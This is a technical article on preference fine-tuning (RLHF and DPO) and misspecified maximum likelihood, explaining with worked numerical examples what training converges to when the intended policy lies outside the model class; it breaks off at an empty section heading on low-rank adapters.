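# What preference fine-tuning converges to when the intended policy lies outside the model class

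## Preference fine-tuning and the assumption that its target can be reached

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and it shapes much of a chat model's tone and manner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still widely use DPO and its relatives because they are simple.

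The usual derivation of each method specifies a behaviour that training should reach. But a model has a fixed architecture and a limited set of adjustable parameters, and there may be no setting of those parameters that produces this behaviour.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A model answers a single prompt with one of three responses, A, B or C. People like B best, A second and C least, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and chooses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At θ = 0 it picks each a third of the time. Raising θ favours A at B's expense, and lowering it does the reverse. Training should make both A and B more likely relative to C, but this model cannot do that because the probability of A times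 the probability of B equals the square of the probability of C at every value of θ. More data or a better optimiser will not change this, though training will still stop at some value of θ.

### From comparisons to a training objective

A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference fine-tuning. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label for the one the rater preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

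To turn such labels into numbers, both methods usually adopt the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal reward, raters choose each half the time. They choose the response with the higher reward 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward.

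In two-stage RLHF, developers first train a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single score. They choose its parameters φ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other, and the average runs over preference pairs. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. They then look for the policy that maximises

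$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big\}.$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, explains that the penalty is there to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

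### The target policy and the step that assumes it is available

The objective has a closed-form solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Write $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is above 1 where the policy makes a response likelier than the reference policy does. Inside the average over responses, the reward and the penalty then combine into $r(x,y) - \beta\log\rho_\pi(x,y)$. Now define

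$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big\{\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising $J$ means minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$. The minimum possible divergence is zero, reached only when $\pi = \pi^*$. When $r$ is the true reward $r^*$, $\pi^*$ is the target policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already described $\pi^*$ as a posterior distribution, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

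In the three-response example with β = 1, the target gives B a probability of 66.5%, A 24.5% and C 9.0%. With β = 10, the penalty dominates, and B gets 36.7%, A 33.2% and C 30.1%, close to the one third that the reference policy gives each response.

Every line of that argument before the last holds for any policy. The last line sets the divergence to zero, which assumes that $\pi^*$ is among the available policies. Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in their appendix, where they maximise over "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning all conditional distributions. Gopalan and colleagues call such a class tabular, as though the model stored a separate adjustable entry for every response to every prompt. A real network can represent only a smaller set of policies, its model class. If $\pi^*$ lies outside that set, the identity for $J$ still holds, but the best available policy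 is the member of the class with the least divergence from $\pi^*$.

### How DPO follows from the target policy

Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the target policy around. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. It is, however, the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. The preference probabilities then depend on the target and reference policies alone. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fitting it by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss:

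$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the reward-model loss again, with $\beta\log\rho_{\pi_\theta} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ in the place of the reward. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward.

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ relies on the earlier assumption that the network can express the target policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewriting the reward in this way loses no generality, because any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof is sound, but it allows that policy to be any distribution, and the network being trained may not be able to express the one it needs. In the three-response example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant.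 The true rewards, shifted so that C has 0, are 1, 2 and 0, which no θ can match. A developer can still minimise the DPO loss, but the derivation no longer explains why the result should be a good policy.

### Why the two methods agree when the target is within reach

A target is realizable if some setting of the trainable parameters produces it. A model class that does not contain its target is misspecified. Realizability depends on both the class and the target. For example, if people had scored A, B and C at 1, 3 and 2, the same one-number model would have reached its target exactly, at θ = −1/β.

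Suppose that the true reward and the target policy $\pi^*$ are both realizable, that data are unlimited and that the optimiser always finds the minimum. Suppose also that the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through intermediates. In two-stage RLHF, the reward loss is then smallest when the model's preference probabilities equal the true ones, which fixes the reward up to a constant for each prompt. These constants do not change the best policy, so the second stage finds $\pi^*$. In DPO, the loss is smallest when differences in implicit reward equal differences in true reward. Only $\pi^*$ satisfies this, because the probabilities must sum to one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that under these conditions both methods achieve the best attainable value of the objective.

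*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that does not need unlimited data. If the reward models and the policies' implicit rewards cover the same set of functions, RLHF and DPO have the same solution on any given dataset. This version also requires realizability, meaning that the policy minimising the DPO loss over all policies must belong to the class.

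### What the target policy stands in for

The target policy is not necessarily the behaviour that designers want, because it depends on the raters' preferences, a reference policy from earlier training, and the chosen value of β. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and the same applies to the target.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show how far the target can stray from the raters' own verdicts. From its definition,

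$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy produces the worse response a hundred times as often as the better one, and the reward difference is 2, so that 88% of raters prefer the better one. With β = 1, the target policy still produces the worse response about 13.5 times as often. With β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, it does so 1.8 times as often. With their default of 0.1, it produces the better response far more often. At the two larger values of β, a model could therefore match its target exactly and still favour the response that most raters considered worse.

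Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that RLHF and DPO pursue different objectives whenever the target ranks a pair the wrong way round. That does not follow for the limit of training. The expected DPO loss is smallest exactly where the equation above holds, whatever the sign of the result, and RLHF converges to the same policy when every policy is available. They also observe that DPO's gradients weaken during training, but this concerns how quickly an optimiser reaches that policy.

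### Three assumptions that can fail separately

The account so far rests on three claims about the world and the models, and each can be false for its own reasons.

One assumption is that a single reward explains the preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the exact condition: each response must have a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ equal $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$ for every pair that raters compare. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, they must choose A over C 69% of the time. If they split evenly between A and C instead, no reward fits. Designers can sometimes make the condition hold, for instance by drawing every winning response from a good generator and every losing one from a bad generator. Human labels are not guaranteed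 to satisfy it, and Swamy and colleagues consider the assumption unreasonable for data pooled across many raters. When the condition fails, there is no true reward, and so no target policy in the sense defined above.

Even if a true reward exists, the class of reward models may not contain it. A reward model that trains a final linear layer on a language model's fixed internal features can express only weighted sums of those features. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 such features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT work, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, as a case where the reward and policy classes plainly differed in capacity.

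The remaining assumption is that the policy class contains the target policy. This assumption can fail even when the reward class is adequate. A reward model with a free score for each of A, B and C would learn the three rewards without error, but the one-number policy still could not represent the target policy. Conversely, the policy may be flexible enough while the reward model is too crude to guide it.

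DPO has no separate reward model. Its reward class is the set of implicit rewards that its policies can produce, so the last two assumptions become one for DPO. Gopalan and colleagues argue that this set usually does not contain the true reward, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs. They describe DPO in that case as a projection, meaning a search for the nearest reward in the set.

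### Projection error, estimation error and optimisation error

A fine-tuned model can miss its target for reasons that have nothing to do with its class. Write $L$ for the expected DPO loss, the average over an unlimited supply of comparisons. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the parameter that minimises $L$ within the class (statisticians call it the pseudo-true parameter), $\hat\theta_n$ the one that minimises the average loss on the $n$ comparisons actually collected, and $\theta_{\text{out}}$ the one that the training run returns. Then

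$$L(\theta_{\text{out}}) - L(\pi^*) = \underbrace{L(\theta^\dagger) - L(\pi^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(\hat\theta_n) - L(\theta^\dagger)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\theta_{\text{out}}) - L(\hat\theta_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The split between approximation and estimation is standard in learning theory. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) traces it to Bottou and Bousquet, who in 2008 already called the trade-off between the two well known. The optimisation term arises because training finds only an approximate minimum. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures that shortfall in the loss on the collected data, which is the loss that training reduces.

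The remedies differ and can conflict. According to *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), more data reduces estimation error but takes more computation to optimise equally well, while a larger class reduces approximation error but can increase estimation error through overfitting. In the three-response example, a million comparisons would nearly eliminate estimation error and a simple search over one number would handle optimisation, but the constraint tying A, B and C together would remain.

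Projection error is the difference between the target policy and its projection, which is the policy that the approximation term compares with the target. A small gap in loss does not guarantee a small difference in behaviour. The loss is an average over the comparisons, so a policy can be badly wrong about responses that raters seldom saw while adding almost nothing to the loss. Terminology also varies, and Shi and colleagues call the effect of limited data an "implicit" misspecification, although more data would remove it.

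Researchers disagree about how large projection error is in practice. Yang and colleagues expect it to be small for networks with more parameters than the data require, whereas Gopalan and colleagues treat a target outside the model class as the normal case. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues measure the error only on pairs in the dataset. A large network might match the target on all those pairs but be unable to match it on all the responses that nobody compared.

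## What maximum likelihood converges to when every model in the class is wrong

Reward modelling, DPO and supervised fine-tuning all use maximum likelihood, which means they choose the parameters that make the raters' labels or the example answers most probable. In the 1960s, statisticians worked out what maximum likelihood converges to when no setting of the parameters is right, and their result applies to any kind of model.

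### From likelihood to KL divergence

Suppose observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come independently from a true distribution $q$, and someone fits a family of models $p_\theta$ that may or may not contain $q$. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average log-probability. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the limit in two steps. By the law of large numbers, the average over the data approaches an average over the true distribution:

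$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(x_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_q \log p_\theta(x).$$

Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ splits that limit into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_q \log q(x) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Only the last term contains θ, so with unlimited data, the θ that maximises the likelihood also minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. This is the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^\dagger$. If the class contains $q$, the minimum is zero and $\theta^\dagger$ is the true parameter.

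Machine-learning papers usually call this divergence, KL(truth || model), the forward KL. It averages over what the truth produces, so it heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that happens often. The RLHF objective contains the reverse KL, KL(policy || target), and outside the realizable case the two divergences generally have different minimisers. The names can mislead, because Csiszár, in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, calls the minimiser of the forward KL the "reverse I-projection".

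The three-response model from the previous section shows what the limit looks like. Suppose a developer has unlimited samples from the target policy with β = 1, which gives B 66.5%, A 24.5% and C 9.0%, and fits the one-number model to them by maximum likelihood. The expected log-likelihood is

$$\theta\,\big(q(A)-q(B)\big) - \log\big(1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}\big),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $p_\theta(A)-p_\theta(B) = q(A)-q(B)$. The solution is $\theta^\dagger \approx -0.68$, where the model gives B 56.6%, A 14.6% and C 28.8%. It reproduces the gap between A and B exactly, at 42 percentage points. It also makes C, the worst response, about twice as likely as A, though the target policy makes A nearly three times as likely as C.

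The match on one quantity occurs because the three-response model is an exponential family, meaning that its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed statistics of the response, plus a fixed baseline and a normalising constant. Here the only statistic equals 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, show that the pseudo-true member of any such family gives these statistics the same averages as the true distribution does. For example, a normal distribution fitted to non-normal data still has the right mean. Quantities that are not averages of the chosen statistics need not match.

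### When the estimate settles and when it does not

The two-step derivation leaves out some conditions. The law of large numbers gives convergence at each θ separately, but the location of the maximum converges only if the whole curve does. Regularity conditions on the model and the data ensure this. The divergence must also have a single minimum, and setting the derivative to zero requires that minimum to be in the interior of the parameter range.

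Robert Berk and Peter Huber seem to have been the first to study the problem, working independently. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the limiting behavior of the Bayesian posterior over θ. Huber (1967) gave very general conditions under which the maximum-likelihood estimate converges. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, put these results in one framework, made the KL interpretation central (Berk had mentioned it in passing) and added tests for detecting a wrong model. White's 1994 monograph extended the theory to dependent data. In a review of that book, *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, Shalizi explains that the estimate no longer has to approach the truth, only the best approximation to it.

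If several members of the class are equally close to the truth, the estimate may never settle. For example, a model of a fair coin might allow only two values for the probability of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, which are equally wrong. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds in favour of 3/4 after $h$ heads and $t$ tails are $3^{h-t}$. The difference $h-t$ is a random walk with a standard deviation of 100 after 10,000 flips, so the posterior almost always puts nearly all its mass on one of the two values. With more flips, the difference eventually crosses zero and the posterior comes to favour the other value just as strongly. Berk proved more generally that the posterior concentrates on a set of parameters that may hold several points, and that it need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior does shrink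 to a single point, and found exponential families well behaved. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior again concentrates near the minimisers of the forward KL.

Neural networks always have some harmless ties, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the policy. Only ties between different policies cause problems.

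There may also be no minimum. If the true policy always answered B, the likelihood of the three-response model would keep rising as θ fell, and no finite θ would be best. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that with finitely many responses an exponential family has a finite solution whenever the true average of its statistics lies strictly inside the range of possible averages. For the three-response model that range runs from −1 to 1, so the target's average of −0.42 guarantees a finite solution. A Bradley-Terry reward can also lack a finite solution. If raters are unanimous about a pair and the reward class is flexible enough, the fitted difference between the two rewards grows without limit. Csiszár and Matúš (2003), in *Information Projections Revisited*, extend exponential families so that a generalised maximum-likelihood estimate can exist where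 the ordinary one doesn't.

### The geometry of projection

We can picture each distribution as a point and the model class as a surface. The true distribution lies off the surface, and $\theta^\dagger$ marks the nearest point on it. If the surface were a flat plane, there would be exactly one nearest point, and the line from the truth to that point would meet the plane at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the truth to any other point on the plane would then equal the squared distance to the nearest point plus the squared distance between the two points on the plane. On a curved surface, neither the single nearest point nor this equality is guaranteed. For example, if the truth is at the centre of a circle, every point on the circle is equally near, and moving the truth slightly in any direction makes the point on that side the nearest.

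KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when its arguments trade places. For exponential families it nevertheless obeys the same relation, with divergences in place of squared distances:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta^\dagger}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^\dagger}\,\|\,p_\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Dymetman gives an elementary proof. The difference between the left-hand side and the first term on the right is the average of $\log\big(p_{\theta^\dagger}(x)/p_\theta(x)\big)$ under $q$. In an exponential family, this logarithm is a constant plus a weighted sum of the statistics. Those statistics have the same averages under $q$ and its projection $p_{\theta^\dagger}$, so averaging the logarithm under $p_{\theta^\dagger}$ instead gives the same value, which is $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^\dagger}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ by definition.

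In the three-response example, the divergence from the target to the reference policy (θ = 0) is 0.266. It splits into 0.129 from the target to its projection and 0.137 from the projection to the reference policy. Fitting θ removes the 0.137, but the 0.129 remains because no policy in the model class is closer to the target than the projection.

The relation holds exactly only if the class is flat in a particular sense. Exponential families, which are flat in log-probabilities, satisfy it, and *The exponential family in abstract information theory* (2013) proves the converse, that a model which satisfies the relation must belong to a generalised exponential family. For the reverse KL, Csiszár shows that if $r$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ over a class that is flat in the probabilities themselves, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$ for every $p$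 in the class. If the class is only convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members, the left-hand side can be larger than the right.

When a model chooses one token from fixed internal features and only the weights on those features are trained, the model class is flat in log-probabilities. If the features are trained too, the class is generally curved. The projection still minimizes the divergence, but the split into two parts holds only approximately. Several models can also tie for the smallest divergence, and a small change in the target distribution can make the projection jump.

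### Dependence on where the inputs come from

Language models and reward models are conditional models, which predict an output from a given input. For these, maximum likelihood minimises an average of divergences,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs in the training data. If some θ matches the truth at every input, it makes every term zero, and $\mu$ has no influence on the answer as long as the inputs are varied enough to identify θ. If no θ does, the fit has to accept larger errors at some inputs to get smaller ones elsewhere, and $\mu$ decides how much each error counts.

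Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) proved in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the best-fitting slopes in linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is not linear. For example, suppose we fit the line $y = bx$ to data from the curve $y = x^2$. Least squares, which is maximum likelihood under normal noise of constant variance, converges to $b = \mathbb{E}[xy]/\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \mathbb{E}[x^3]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$. If the inputs are 1 and 2, equally often, this slope is 9/5.

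| Inputs, equally often | Limit of b | Predicted y | True y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.8 | 1.8, 3.6 | 1, 4 |
| 3, 4 | 3.64 | 10.9, 14.6 | 9, 16 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 3.3, 6.7, 10, 13.3 | 1, 4, 9, 16 |

These data have no noise. Two laboratories, one working with inputs 1 and 2 and the other with 3 and 4, would still report 1.8 and 3.64 after a billion observations each. Each has found the best line for its own inputs. Pooling their data gives 3.33, above the midpoint of 2.72, because larger inputs carry more weight in the squared error. If they had fitted $y = bx + cx^2$, which contains the truth, both would have found $b = 0$ and $c = 1$.

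A narrow range of inputs can also hide that the model is wrong. With inputs 3 and 3.1, the fitted line has a slope of 3.05 and its predictions are off by less than 2%, so in noisy data the model would look correct. At an input of 1, it predicts 3.05, but the true value is 1.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, extend the argument to maximum likelihood in general and define a fitted quantity as well-specified if its limit does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. They test for this by reweighting the data towards different inputs and checking whether the estimate moves. They applied the test to counts of homeless people in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient on the share of minority residents was indistinguishable from zero, but it averaged two opposite patterns. The association appeared negative when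 they gave more weight to tracts where that share was low, and positive when they gave more weight to tracts where it was high.

Reweighting can also be a remedy, within limits. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study models trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. They prove that if the model class is correct, plain maximum likelihood on the training data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. If the class is wrong, this no longer holds, and weighting each example by how much more common its input is in use than in training can be the best available choice. The weights must be finite, however, so the training data must cover the inputs that matter. For example, no weighting of inputs 1 and 2 can raise $b$ above 2, so reweighting them cannot bring it to 3.64.

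Ge and colleagues expect large models to be approximately correct, while Buja and colleagues regard misspecification as nearly universal. Yang and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues disagree in a similar way about preference fine-tuning. In preference data, $\mu$ includes the pair weights, or how often raters compare each pair of responses.

### What the pseudo-true parameter promises

By definition, $\theta^\dagger$ has the lowest expected training loss in the class, averaged over the distribution of inputs in the training data. White writes in the abstract that the limit is well defined but may or may not equal the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even when it does, the usual standard errors can be wrong, which is why the sandwich estimator is needed.

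Another standard can favour a quite different member of the class. In the three-response example, moving θ from −0.68 to −2.3 cuts the probability of C from 28.8% to 9.0%, matching the target policy. The probability of B rises to 90%, and the average true reward rises from 2.28 to 2.81. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid C would choose this setting. Maximum likelihood does not select it, because the probability of A falls below 1%, compared with 24.5% under the target, and this raises the forward KL from 0.13 to 0.61.

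The discrepancy can be much larger for long sequences. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study next-token prediction, which is maximum likelihood applied to text. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, whose square is $\sum(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$. This distance limits how far a model's output can fall short of the target's on any quality score between 0 and 1. They construct cases in which the best model in the class has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the truth. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, maximum likelihood picks a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$ for sequences of $H$ tokens, up to a constant ceiling.

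These are worst cases and do not show how often language models behave this way. The growth with length disappears if the class comes close to the truth in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to things that happen. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a different estimator, which requires too much computation to use in practice, gets within a constant factor of the best model from the same kind of data, whatever the length, so the extra error in their examples comes from the choice of loss.

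## Why a large language model may be unable to express the intended policy

The three-response model cannot express the intended policy because it has only one adjustable parameter. Language models have billions, so they might not have this limitation.

### More responses than parameters

Gopalan and colleagues make the simplest argument, which compares the number of parameters with the number of prompt-response pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. If there are $m$ pairs in all, a reward function is a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and the network's implicit rewards form a surface with far fewer dimensions.

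This count alone doesn't show that a network can't express the intended policy. The network almost certainly couldn't match a reward picked at random from the whole space, but human preferences aren't random. If raters cared only about politeness, and a network had one parameter that made each response likelier in proportion to its politeness, that parameter would be enough however large $m$ was. To show that a network can't express a policy, we need some reason why the policy's structure doesn't match the network's.

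### The output layer

One mismatch comes from the last step of the computation. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes how a language model turns the text so far into a vector of $D$ numbers. An "unembedding" matrix converts this vector into a score, or logit, for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. $V$ is usually much larger than $D$, but because the logits are computed from only $D$ numbers, they can vary in at most $D$ directions, which are the same for every prompt.

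The three-response model is the smallest case. If A, B and C are single tokens, then θ is a vector with $D = 1$, and the unembedding weights are 1, −1 and 0. Training the weights as well would solve the problem for one prompt, since weights of 1, 2 and 0 fit the true rewards exactly (with β = 1). But suppose people like A best as a response to a second prompt, so that the target needs logits of 2, 1 and 0. No single set of weights fits both prompts, because with $D = 1$ the differences between logits must have the same proportions for every prompt. With $D = 2$, one set of weights can fit both targets.

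In real models $D$ is in the thousands. If only a few hundred tokens are plausible at some point in a text, a vector that long can usually set their relative probabilities freely, so the limit is probably mild for most preferences.

### What the next token has to encode

Generating text one token at a time does not in itself limit which policies a model can express. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander et al., 2025) proves an exact one-to-one correspondence between distributions over whole responses and next-token policies. The target policy is such a distribution, so some next-token policy reproduces it. But the proof assumes that each token's score can be chosen freely after every possible beginning of a response, and finding those scores requires working backwards from the end of every possible response.

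Shi and colleagues write out what the scores must be. The target policy chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} r^*(x,y_{\le t}) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response,}\\[4pt] \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\exp\!\big(q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

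The score of the last token is the reward of the finished response. The score of an earlier token is a kind of average reward over everything the reference policy might write next, which is why researchers call $q^*$ a soft value function. This average is close to the ordinary average reward when β is large and to the best available reward when β is small.

A two-token example shows what this requires of a policy. Suppose a model answering an arithmetic question first names a method, "Recall" or "Compute", and then gives an answer. The reference policy picks each method half the time. It gets the answer right 10% of the time after "Recall" and 50% of the time after "Compute". Raters give a right answer a reward of 2 and a wrong one 0, whatever the method. With β = 1, "Recall" scores $\log(0.1e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49$ and "Compute" scores $\log(0.5e^2 + 0.5) = 1.43$.

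| First token | Reference policy | Right answers, reference | q* | Target policy | Right answers, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 10% | 0.49 | 28% | 45% |
| Compute | 50% | 50% | 1.43 | 72% | 88% |

A reward model for this task only needs to recognise a right answer, but before producing any answer, the policy also has to encode how often the reference policy would be right after each opening. If the reference policy had been equally accurate with both methods, the same reward would have left the choice of method at 50–50.

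A response of several hundred tokens needs such a score at every step. Shi and colleagues infer that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, and suggest that this is why small reward models often work acceptably while small policies do not. Swamy and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry as a gap between generating and verifying. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward of the first token depends on a few features but its $q^*$ depends on many. They chose the features to produce this effect, and the class still contains the target, so the extra complexity increases the data needed but causes no projection error. The task therefore doesn't prove the wider claim about misspecification, though that claim is plausible.

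Complexity theory has firmer results for extreme cases. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) shows that models with limited computation per token cannot represent distributions whose next-token probabilities are hard to compute, unless their parameter count grows extremely fast with sequence length. More training data does not remove this limit. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) similarly shows that exact conditioning on a property of the whole text can be hard even when next-token probabilities can be computed efficiently.

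For example, suppose the prompt is a logical formula, the response sets each variable to true or false in turn, and the reference policy chooses each value by a coin flip. Raters reward settings that make the formula true. A reward model can check a finished response by substituting the values into the formula. But the target probability of starting with "true" depends on how many of the settings that make the formula true begin that way, and nobody knows an efficient way to count them for formulas in general.

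Most preferences are not like this. If raters reward a polite opening, the first few tokens determine the reward, so $q^*$ is about as simple as the reward itself.

### Errors that grow with the length of the response

The reference policy usually comes from next-token training too and may already be misspecified. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that its error can then grow with response length, and this increase can be large. Suppose the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the truth, which limits its shortfall on any quality score to 0.01. For responses of 1,000 tokens, maximum likelihood can select a model with a squared distance on the order of 0.1, which allows a shortfall of about 0.3.

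This can happen because the log-loss adds up over tokens. Suppose one model matches the true distribution except in one response in 10,000, where it loses 1 unit of log-probability on each of 1,000 tokens. Its average loss above the minimum is 0.1 per response. A second model is slightly wrong everywhere, with an average loss above the minimum of 0.00009 per token, or 0.09 per 1,000-token response. Maximum likelihood selects the second model, even though the first is almost always exactly right.

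When the model class contains the true distribution, Rohatgi and colleagues cite a bound on the squared distance that shrinks with more data and does not depend on length. Under misspecification, they show that no loss built from separate per-token terms can prevent the error factor from growing with length in every case, although the misspecification in that proof is exponentially small in the length. For models that are linear in fixed features, they prove that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor below every power of the length, given a standard cryptographic assumption. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they can divide the factor by any chosen constant in polynomial time, but the running time rises with the constant.

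These theorems concern pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. They do not directly cover reinforcement learning. They also do not directly cover DPO, because its loss compares whole responses.

### Low-rank adapters and frozen layers

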